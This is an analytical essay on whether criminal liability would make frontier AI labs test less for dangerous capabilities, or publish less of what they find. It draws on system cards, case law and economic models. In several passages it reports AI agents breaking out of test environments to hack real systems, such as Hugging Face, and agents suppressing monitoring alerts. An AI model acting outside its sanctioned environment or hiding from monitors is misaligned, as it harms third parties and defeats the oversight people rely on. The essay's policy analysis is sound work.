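# Would the threat of criminal charges make frontier AI labs stop testing for dangerous capabilities?

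## What labs test for, what they publish, and who could be charged

Frontier AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could do serious harm, such as hacking a network or helping someone make a weapon, and they publish some of the results. Some US legislators want these companies to face criminal as well as civil liability when their systems hack, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Critics of criminal liability fear that prosecutors would use what a lab knows about its own models as evidence against it, and that labs would therefore choose to learn less about them.

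Suppose a lab tests a new model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. The lab adds safeguards and releases the model. Months later, a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's records system. A prosecutor opens an investigation and asks for the test report, because it shows what the lab knew before the release. The lab's lawyers may also want the report in court, because it records the precautions the lab took. But a lab that had never run the test would have no report to hand over. Would a lab that foresaw this still run the test?

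### From a test to a release decision

A dangerous-capability test, or dangerous-capability evaluation, checks whether a model can do serious harm. A simple test for hacking is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers build a practice system with security flaws, hide a piece of text inside, and count how often the model gets in and retrieves it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

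To act on a score like that, a lab needs rules for which results call for which precautions. Labs write these rules down in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI rates its models separately for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and the ability to improve AI itself. The highest rating is Critical, followed by High.

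Two OpenAI releases from the summer of 2026 fall on either side of the threshold for a Critical rating. The GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra could find security flaws and build parts of an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. They could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves, so OpenAI rated them High. Eight weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about and work out how to attack through them, even when the targets are strongly defended. It needs suitable tools and access to do this, but not step-by-step human direction.

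OpenAI released Astra anyway, with stronger protections. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that these included stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The industry analyst Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, describes a phased rollout with access based on trust. The Critical rating therefore led to precautions, not a ban. That is a defensible way to run a framework, but the label could look bad in court, because less than a year earlier Axios had told its readers that Critical was the level at which models are unsafe.

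Anthropic handled a similar finding by releasing one new model in two configurations in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

Both companies adopted the safeguards because of their test results. A lab that stopped testing would therefore no longer know which safeguards a model needed, or whether it needed any.

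### What a system card contains, and what stays inside

Labs publish their results mainly in a system card, also called a model card, which accompanies the model. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. Such a card usually gives the model's rating under the lab's safety framework, the tests behind the rating, and the safeguards that followed.

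Some cards contain more than test scores. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named its hacking tests, compared the results with those of earlier models, and reported that METR, a private outside evaluator, had reached findings consistent with its own. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after labs disclosed that, during testing, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had acted on real systems outside the test environment. The new estimate was Anthropic's judgement rather than the result of a calculation, and a prosecutor in a later case could quote it.

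Cards are also dated. The Astra card's change log shows that OpenAI (2026) added a note about updated alignment evaluations on 22 September and an appendix about a new agent product a week later. A dated log is convenient evidence for a court trying to establish what a company knew and when.

Still, the lab chooses what goes into a card. It can leave out the full transcripts of what the model did, results for versions it never released, engineers' messages, and the argument over whether to release the model. Outsiders occasionally learn that something is missing. After OpenAI published its account of one testing incident, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley complained to the company that it had "redacted many important details", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In his own letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a *Time* article in which an OpenAI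 staff member called the episode a big warning shot to the outside world, but said that related incidents had been happening internally. The letters establish that the public version was incomplete, but not that OpenAI hid a test result. Redactions can have innocent reasons, such as keeping an attack method out of circulation.

Prosecutors can still obtain information that a lab leaves out of a card, because a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, covers internal papers as well as public ones. California's attorney general has already served one on OpenAI for details of model security and risk, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Withholding information from the public mostly makes investigators less likely to know what to ask for.

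### The ladder of fault

For most crimes a prosecutor must prove an act and also a state of mind, or at least a lack of care. This second element is the fault standard. From the hardest to prove to the easiest, the steps are:

- Intent: the defendant meant to do the forbidden thing or to bring about the harm.
- Knowledge: the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if unaware that the law forbade it.
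- Recklessness: the defendant was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead.
- Negligence: the defendant failed to see or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have seen, which statutes often express as "should have known".
- Strict liability: the defendant answers for the harm whatever it knew and however careful it was.

Most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on crimes involving generative AI. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the incriminating facts. A lab that cancels a test because it fears the result may therefore gain less protection than it hopes.

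The guide's older cases give a sense of how much warning it takes to convict someone. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and tolerated it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors saw "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder and manslaughter after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had kept walking them unmuzzled despite repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. The state's supreme court held that the murder charge required only awareness of endangering another person's life.

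Knoller had specific warnings and did almost nothing about them. A dangerous-capability test also gives a lab a specific warning, which makes its position somewhat more like Knoller's. Safeguards added after the test make it less like Knoller's, by an amount that depends on how good they are. A jury would judge that after the harm had occurred.

The hospital case is also harder to prosecute because a customer committed the crime. To convict the lab of aiding and abetting, the prosecutor would generally have to prove that it acted in order to help the crime succeed, not just that it knew some customers would misuse its product. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. The Justice Department indicted FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that officials had warned the company several times, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the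 pharmacies the same service as everyone else. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, had rewritten prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation and coached the advertisers, and convictions followed. A lab that builds safeguards against hacking is very different from Backpage. If its test report puts it at legal risk, the risk comes mostly from offences that require only recklessness or negligence.

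### Charging the company and charging an executive

US federal courts treat a company as guilty of a crime when an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The penalty is a fine and sometimes a period of court supervision. To convict an executive of most crimes, a prosecutor has to connect the executive personally to the act and prove what they knew. A convicted executive can go to prison.

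Prosecutors have charged companies, including Ford and FedEx, and individuals. In the Backpage case, they indicted seven individuals; the chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified, and three more officers were convicted at trial. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has left both options open in his criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the gunman in a university shooting. He is considering liability for the corporation itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). His subpoena also demanded charts of OpenAI's executives and senior managers for three dates, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

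Who is charged may affect testing as much as the fault standard does. Shareholders bear a fine, but a prison sentence falls on an individual, who may also have decided which tests to run and approved the release. A report addressed to that person by name is evidence of what they knew. They have a stronger motive than any shareholder to avoid learning of a troubling result, but also a stronger motive to be able to prove that somebody checked.

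### Where enforcement stands

A US lab currently faces little risk of federal charges for harm its models cause without anyone's instruction. The risk of state charges is less clear because nobody has tested it in court.

The federal position rests more on public remarks than on formal policy. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported the main remarks for the Associated Press on 24 September. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no plans to regulate AI, but also that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". FBI director Kash Patel took a narrower position when Hawley questioned him about the testing incidents at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, which the Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* (2026) dates to 15 September. Patel said the bureau should pursue people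 who create models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", which is the most culpable mental state. On Patel's approach, the FBI would not pursue anyone over a test report that proves only knowledge of a risk. The bureau had announced no investigation of the incidents when Tucker wrote.

But Patel was describing how to spend the bureau's resources, and a successor could spend them differently. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so an executive who approves a release in 2026 has to consider the next administration as well as this one.

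The former prosecutors Tucker interviewed disagreed about how far existing law reaches. Michael Zweiback, former head of the cyber and intellectual property section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If the damage to others was substantial, he said, the department would have to consider making an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, noted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, uses the words "knowingly" and "intentionally". Nothing indicates that the labs told their agents to enter anyone's network, and Raj thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say the labs intended them to. Sid Mody, a former cybercrime prosecutor at the department, thought the law could develop in several directions.

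Zweiback was talking about testing incidents, in which the test itself does the harm. A lab could reduce its exposure from such incidents by sealing its test environments better, without losing any knowledge. The hospital case is different because someone else does the harm, and a prosecutor then uses knowledge that the test produced.

Leonard Bailey, another former official, who headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, agrees with Raj. He told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not be looking at a charge under the current hacking law. Under the department's guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks it is getting harder for labs to claim they were unaware. The first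 company whose agents broke out could say it was surprised, but after several incidents no company can. Kajunju's argument is persuasive on recklessness but weaker on knowledge, because a lab can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that its own agent is now inside a particular company's server. The argument also implies that a lab may not protect itself by not testing, because a rival's disclosure can alert it to the risk.

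As of early December 2026, no criminal charges against a frontier lab or its executives were publicly known. Florida's criminal investigation, which began in April, had produced none, and OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting (Fortune, 2026). California responded to the testing incidents with a lawsuit, not criminal charges, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The only federal criminal case involving a lab that autumn was unrelated to testing. Prosecutors accused an OpenAI employee of bugging the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Evidence about how labs would behave under a serious threat of prosecution therefore has to come from weaker threats or from other industries.

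### Four possible responses

The worry that prosecution would "stop testing" covers four different things a lab might do, and they would not do equal damage.

A lab could test less, either by dropping a test or by running it with too little effort to reveal what the model can do. Nobody would then have that knowledge, and the safeguards that depend on it would be lost too.

A lab could test as much as before but write less down. It could replace memos with spoken briefings, or have lawyers commission the work so that it can claim legal privilege over the results. The engineers would still know what the model can do, but the lab could lose that knowledge when they left. This would be the hardest of the four responses to detect from outside. The law also limits it, since destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in becoming public,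 fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve records, as Mack reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026).

A lab that responded by publishing less would still have its tests and files, and could still act on what it learned. Customers, legislators, researchers at other labs and anyone else who relies on system cards to judge a model would have less information. This response is the easiest to observe, because anyone can compare this year's card with last year's, but a lab could publish a less detailed card while testing more.

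Finally, a lab could move its dangerous-capability testing to a private evaluator such as METR or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Somebody would then still know what the model can do. Whether this lowers the lab's risk of criminal charges depends on whether the evaluator shares its findings, since a lab that receives them knows as much as if it had run the tests itself. But without the findings, the lab cannot use them to fix the model.

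## The case that labs would choose not to know

A test for dangerous capabilities gives a lab specific knowledge of a danger, which can turn negligence into recklessness, and the report proves that the lab had that knowledge. Some of the executives who read such reports also decide how much testing the lab does. If they could be prosecuted, they might test less to lower their own risk of prison.

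This is defensive ignorance, which means choosing not to learn or record a risk because someone could later use the knowledge as evidence. It doesn't require a cover-up. Suppose a safety team has proposed twelve tests but has time for only eight before the release date. A lawyer mentions that two of them could produce documents that would look bad in court, as Meta's internal research did. The team includes those two among the four it drops and records the schedule as the reason, which is true but incomplete. Or the team runs all twelve, but gives the hacking test poor tools and a short time limit, and honestly reports a low score. An outsider could hardly tell either decision from ordinary prioritising. That is the best reason to take the argument seriously, even for someone who thinks well of the people who run these companies.

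### Who makes the argument

Writers on AI policy have made parts of this argument, mostly about civil liability. The closest version is in Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Haykel considers giving companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and publish information about their systems, and writes that in principle this "encourages companies to be fully open about their practices". If so, liability presumably makes them less open. But Haykel is writing about lawsuits over AI agents, such as one that bought $31 worth of eggs without permission, and does not predict that labs would stop testing if they faced prosecution.

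In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue instead that thorough records of safety work lower a responsible developer's legal exposure by showing that it took care.

The full argument comes from the law of toxic products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, describes a person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical. To sue the manufacturer, that person needs research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do this research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody will. The claim then fails for lack of evidence, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If the manufacturer does the research and finds a hazard, it has produced the plaintiff's evidence, which Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of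 the art, but plaintiffs can often choose a court that does not. Even where the defence is available, a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short. The company then loses the defence, and the bad results stay in evidence.

Wagner's figures come from a 1984 study by the National Research Council. It found no toxicity information for about 80% of some 48,500 chemicals that manufacturers could sell without prior testing. The figure was 25% for drugs, which need testing and approval before sale, and 38% for pesticides.

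These numbers fit the argument, but they do not show how much of the ignorance came from fear of lawsuits. Wagner blames the liability rules only in part, and gives other reasons a chemical company might have skipped testing even without fear of lawsuits. A cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, competitors could use the results for free, and customers assumed that products were safe. The comparison with drugs does suggest that firms test more when they cannot sell a product without testing it.

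Wagner (2004) later argued that firms facing high stakes also pay to discredit public research suggesting that their activities are harmful. A lab that behaved this way would cut its own tests and also try to discredit its outside evaluators.

### When a firm gains by learning

Economists have modelled a firm's choice between learning about a risk and staying ignorant. The standard starting point is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014) summarises Shavell's results and extends the model.

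In their version, a firm does not know whether an accident with its product would do great or small damage. It chooses how much to spend on precautions, and its expected cost is that spending plus the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. Without knowing the damage, it must choose one level of precaution to suit the average case. If it finds out, it can spend more on a dangerous product and less on a safe one, which lowers the total cost to society. Under strict liability the firm pays for all the damage, so it keeps the saving. Shavell concluded that such a firm would learn as much as society would want it to.

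Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care pays no damages. An earlier analysis by Shavell and Louis Kaplow found that this could make firms spend too much on learning about risks, the opposite of the concern here. Shavell's 1992 paper found that the result depends on whether a court looks only at the precautions the firm took or also asks whether the firm should have informed itself.

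Both results assume that firms are indifferent to risk and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop these assumptions and find that a firm may prefer ignorance even when information is free. An ignorant firm can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk, but once it learns that its product is dangerous, it has to pay the higher price for dangerous products. They say their analysis does not cover non-monetary penalties, because nobody can insure against them. It therefore does not explain why an executive who fears prison would prefer ignorance.

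Wagner argues, in a criticism of Shavell, that strict liability encourages research only if plaintiffs can win without the manufacturer's own findings. This problem never arises in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, because the courts work perfectly and can check afterwards how much care the firm took, so a test report would add nothing to what they already knew. The argument for defensive ignorance is about courts that depend on the report.

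Arlen (1994) studied companies that are liable for their employees' crimes in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*), Arlen explained that prosecutors often need a company's evidence to convict the individuals responsible, and that a company has no reason to supply it if it is liable whatever it does.

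Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's salespeople fix prices ten times a year, and that the authorities catch one case in ten and fine the company $100 million for each case they catch. Its expected fines are $100 million a year. The company then sets up a monitoring programme, which cuts the number of cases to six. But investigators can use the programme's records, and they now catch half of the cases. Expected fines rise to $300 million a year, although the company has prevented four crimes. If the law reduced the fine to $30 million per case for companies that monitor and report, expected fines would fall to $90 million, and the programme would save the company money if it cost less than $10 million a year.

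*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends this kind of reduction, with high penalties that are lowered if the company has done its duty to monitor, investigate and report. It distinguishes preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without changing the chance of punishment, from policing measures, which raise that chance. A dangerous-capability test is partly preventive and partly policing, because it shows the lab which safeguards to add and produces a report that a prosecutor can use.

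The model fits labs only partly. Arlen and Kraakman focus mainly on employees who break the law deliberately and whom the company might otherwise never catch, whereas everyone would notice a hospital losing its records. The lab's test would do little to reveal that crime, but it would matter later, when a prosecutor tried to prove what the lab knew. Arlen and Kraakman also don't address whether the liability should be criminal or civil, so they don't estimate what the threat of prison would add.

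The argument is also not a case for abolishing corporate criminal liability. Arlen (2022) defends such liability in *Countering Capture*, arguing that companies could more easily use political influence to weaken a purely civil system. Legislators have also tried to remove the penalty for knowledge while keeping the underlying offence. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had given companies some form of legal privilege for their own environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman thought these laws were flawed too, because they did not give firms the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

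### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real lab. Money is in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the model is dangerous | 0.2 |
| c | cost of the test | 0.5 |
| f | cost of a fix | 10 |
| q | chance of harm from a dangerous model without the fix | 0.05 |
| r | chance of harm from a dangerous model with the fix | 0.01 |
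| K | penalty if harm follows a positive test | 1,000 |
| U | penalty if harm follows and the lab ran no test | 0 |
| B | other benefits of having tested | 0 |

A lab that tests pays c for certain. With probability p the result is positive and the lab pays f for the fix. Even then harm may follow, with probability r, and bring the penalty K. Subtracting the other benefits, testing costs c + pf + prK − B on average. A lab that does not test pays only if the model is dangerous and does harm, so its average cost is pqU. Testing pays when

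c + pf + prK − B < pqU.

With the values in the table, the test costs $0.5 million, the fix costs 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million on average, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.01 × $1,000 million = $2 million. Testing therefore has an expected cost of $4.5 million and not testing costs nothing, so a lab that cared only about these costs would not test.

The public would want the lab to test. Testing and fixing cost $2.5 million on average and reduce the chance of harm from 1% to 0.2%. If the harm would cost the public $1 billion, that reduction saves the public $8 million on average.

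But the criminal penalty accounts for only $2 million of the $4.5 million. If K were zero, the test and the fix would still cost $2.5 million and not testing would still cost nothing, so this lab would not test. Real labs do test, which suggests their B is not zero. On these numbers, a lab facing no penalty runs the test when B is above $2.5 million, and a lab facing the criminal penalty runs it when B is above $4.5 million, so the threat of prosecution stops only tests whose other benefits are worth between those amounts. A lab would still run a test it needs to sell the model to banks, but it might drop an exploratory test for an ability that no customer has asked about. Exploratory tests may be the most likely to find something new.

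If a better fix reduced the chance of harm to 0.2% instead of 1%, the expected penalty for knowing would fall from $2 million to $400,000. A lab with good safeguards therefore has little to fear from its own test results. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for a lab that doubts it could fix what it found.

This simplified calculation assumes that the test is perfectly accurate, that a lab always fixes a danger it finds, and that moral concerns don't affect the lab's decision. It also treats the lab as a single decision-maker with a single set of finances.

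### The executive's interest and the company's

In the worked example, testing can benefit the company but hurt the executive who approves it. If the test has other benefits worth $6 million to the company, the company gains $1.5 million by testing, even after allowing for the criminal penalty. The executive owns 1% of the company, so their share of the gain is $15,000. But suppose they would also face personal conviction if harm followed a positive test, and they dread this as much as losing $50 million. The chance of conviction is 0.2%, so the expected personal cost is $100,000 and the test leaves the executive $85,000 worse off.

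The company could close a gap of that size by raising the executive's pay. Arlen and Kraakman expect firms to do something like this for unintentional wrongs, raising wages to cover their employees' expected liability. But some people would not risk prison for any pay that a board would approve, and a board cannot easily tell whether an executive who took the money then demanded thorough tests or weak ones.

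The gap also explains why legislators want to reach executives. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, observes that managers are prime targets for incentives to control corporate crime because they have power over employees, and that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers' behaviour. The same power would let a frightened manager deprive a testing programme of resources, or pass the decision to someone junior. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, traces the development of corporate criminal law to this kind of risk shifting between companies and their employees.

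Still, personal liability can push an executive towards testing, because a fix makes harm less likely. In the example, harm is five times as likely without the test and the fix. An executive who counted only their own legal risk would want the test if the penalty they faced for ignorance was more than a fifth of the penalty for knowledge. Including the $15,000 share of the company's gain lowers that threshold slightly. The executive's choice therefore depends more on the penalty they expect for not testing than on the maximum sentence.

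Wagner cites research on managers who put off safety work because they expected to have changed jobs before the consequences appeared. A manager has plenty of time to leave if a chemical takes thirty years to cause cancer, but an AI model can do harm within months of its release, while the same people are still in charge.

### Where the argument is weakest

The argument depends on a lab being able to remain ignorant. Chemical manufacturers often could, because nobody else was likely to test their chemicals. Government scientists took six to eight years to study a single chemical, and by 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances that federal agencies had nominated.

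Customers and independent researchers can start probing a model the day it is released, so a lab cannot keep outsiders from examining it. The lab also sells its models partly on their skill at writing software, so it measures that skill closely. A model that is very good at finding faults in code is probably good at exploiting them, so a frontier lab could not plausibly claim it had no idea its model might help a hacker.

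A lab could remain ignorant of the details of what its model can do. A high score for programming does not establish that a model can break into a well-defended network without help, and a prosecutor may need that more specific fact to prove recklessness. To prove wilful blindness, the prosecutor would need evidence of why the lab had skipped the test. For the twelve proposed tests, the only reason on file is the schedule.

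An organisation can also follow every required procedure and still avoid learning what matters. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. That research does not attribute the overlooking to fear of prosecution, but it makes such ignorance believable in a highly technical industry with a lot of paperwork.

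The assumption that ignorance carries no penalty, so that U is zero, is weaker still. In Wagner's cases ignorance protects the manufacturer because the victim cannot prove what caused the disease. Wagner limits the argument to such delayed harms and accepts that consumers can prove immediate ones more easily. The harm from an attack on a hospital is immediate, and investigators may recover the attacker's exchanges with the model, which could show its part in the crime even if the lab had never tested it. Biological weapons are closer to Wagner's cases. If someone made a pathogen with the help of a model, several textbooks and a university course, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the model had made the difference. The best evidence might be the lab's own study comparing people who had used the model with people who had not, so labs have a much stronger incentive to avoid that kind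 of test.

Courts can also fault a company for failing to look. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 US case in which a tugboat's owner was at fault for not fitting a working radio, even though most tugboats did not have one. By the same reasoning, a lab could not excuse skipping a test by showing that its competitors had skipped it too, especially if its own published safety framework had promised the test. This is civil law, and criminal negligence usually requires a worse lapse. Even so, U can change the outcome without matching K. In the worked example, if testing has no other benefits, it pays once U exceeds $450 million, less than half the penalty for harm after a positive test.

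Legislators or courts could also penalize labs directly for failing to test. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, proposed treating a chemical company's failure to test as a public nuisance in itself, even if nobody could yet show an injury. Under such a rule, a lab that didn't test its model would face a penalty even if the model had not yet caused any harm.

Some of the benefits of testing are legal, because a report that proves a lab knew about a danger may also prove that it took care. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews about nuclear security with judges, lawyers and insurers, which indicated that thorough records of good governance can greatly reduce a company's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced the penalties for companies with compliance programmes. A lab that found a danger and fixed it well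 could hope for similar treatment.

A lab could not count on testing to help its legal defence, though. The manufacturers Wagner describes had a defence on paper but still had reason to doubt that a jury would accept it, and a lab that has tested thoroughly will be defending its safeguards after they have failed. A cautious lawyer will therefore put a low value on the legal part of B unless a statute or a prosecutor's written policy sets out in advance the legal benefit of testing.

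## The case that testing would continue, in public or in private

The main reason to expect labs to keep testing under a threat of prosecution is that testing helps them build and sell models, even if a cautious lawyer puts little value on a test report as a legal defence. It is less clear whether they would keep publishing the results. They might, because a lab is easier to defend if it can prove it was careful. Or lawyers might take charge of the findings, so that only a few people inside the lab learn what the model can do.

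### Why labs might keep testing and publishing

A lab cannot improve a model without measuring it. Engineers test a model repeatedly during training to see whether each change has made it better at the work customers pay for. For a model that writes software, many of those tests also measure skills a hacker needs. Labs also need to test their safeguards, because security staff often make requests that look like a hacker's, and a filter that blocks them all will lose the lab those customers. A lab that dropped every test related to hacking would therefore sell a worse product.

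This argument applies to some dangers much better than others. A lab can build a model that programs well without learning whether the model would get a novice further towards making a pathogen than a search engine would. Product tests also tend to measure ordinary performance, whereas a thorough dangerous-capability test tries to find the most a model can do by giving it good tools, many attempts and no safeguards. A lab under threat of prosecution could keep every product test and still cut back on thorough dangerous-capability tests.

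The legal argument for testing is that a lab cannot show its precautions were reasonable unless it measured the danger. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes a crime for companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, and writes that a lab taking safety seriously enough "would have little to worry about". A trial would examine the lab's safeguards in public. Suppose the lab in the hospital case had found its model's hacking ability in March, built a filter, spent three weeks attacking the filter and released the model only when the attacks stopped working. Its lawyers could give the jury a dated account of that work, whereas a lab that had run no tests could offer only its engineers' testimony that they had thought the model was safe.

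Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion about civil suits. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. They think the company could plausibly be liable, partly because it skipped that evaluation. They add that many labs have publicly acknowledged the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it harder for any of them to call such misuse unforeseeable. Courts also generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, which would count against a lab that stopped testing while its rivals continued.

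Slabe's reassurance depends on how much safety work a jury would think was enough. Good records help a lab that found a danger and dealt with it, but they hurt one that found a danger, argued about it for a month and released the model with a weak fix because a competitor was about to launch. Most labs probably have records of both kinds. The prospect of a trial therefore gives a lab a good reason to test if it expects to act on the results, and a much weaker reason if it doesn't.

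In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) describes the effect of being personally liable for the safety of hair-growth supplements sold by Nutrafol, a company Tsetis cofounded. An executive can learn what to test from a safety checklist, Tsetis writes, but "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". If AI executives reacted the same way, the threat of charges would protect the exploratory tests that a lab would drop first if it considered only its costs. Tsetis also remembers making sure that bad news reached the top of the company early. This is one executive's account of their own good conduct, and a supplement is much easier to test than a general-purpose model. Tsetis also leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. But Tsetis has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and could lose money if the idea turns out badly.

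Other advocates of liability expect it to produce more care. On the podcast AXRP, in the episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that damages would leave it to the labs, which have most of the expertise, to work out what is safe. Weil would want a lab that was unsure about a system to wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to examine it. The economist Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, goes further and wants the people who run AI companies to know that they could go to prison. Fear of prison may well make executives more careful, but careful people do not always write down what they find, and they publish it even less often.

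A lab that stopped testing might still learn of a danger from a victim. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, Hugging Face found the July 2026 break-in and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own products were responsible. A lab that finds out this way is in the worst legal position, because the harm has happened and it has no record of trying to prevent it. But a capability that nobody has used yet leaves no trace in a victim's server logs. Even break-ins can go unnoticed. Slabe recounts that Anthropic found three in its own past test runs only after the Hugging Face case prompted it to look.

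One reason for a lab to publish is that state attorneys general already treat silence as a wrong. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" and answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Both suits are civil and neither attorney general has yet proved these claims, but a lab's lawyers could not conclude from them that saying nothing is safe.

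When California sued OpenAI, a spokesperson responded that the company had released a detailed technical report and had commissioned and published a separate independent one (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). So at least one lab facing a lawsuit thought its published reports helped its case, or at any rate its reputation.

The same reports also helped state attorneys general pursue OpenAI. Bonta drew on the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and on research it published a month later about the difficulty of supervising more capable models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's lawyers had already relied heavily on OpenAI's blog post about the break-in when they demanded documents. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*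 (Office of the Alabama Attorney General, 2026) defines the incident partly by the post as it stood on 6 August and quotes the post in three of its sixteen requests.

### How the results could go quiet

A lawyer who had read that subpoena might advise a lab to keep testing but stop publishing blog posts about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who generally favour liability, warn that it could discourage companies from documenting risks as well as investigating them. A lab can avoid much of the documentation problem by changing who commissions the tests and who is told the results.

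Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. A company that publishes a finding can lose this protection because the finding is no longer confidential, and a court may then order it to hand over related documents too.

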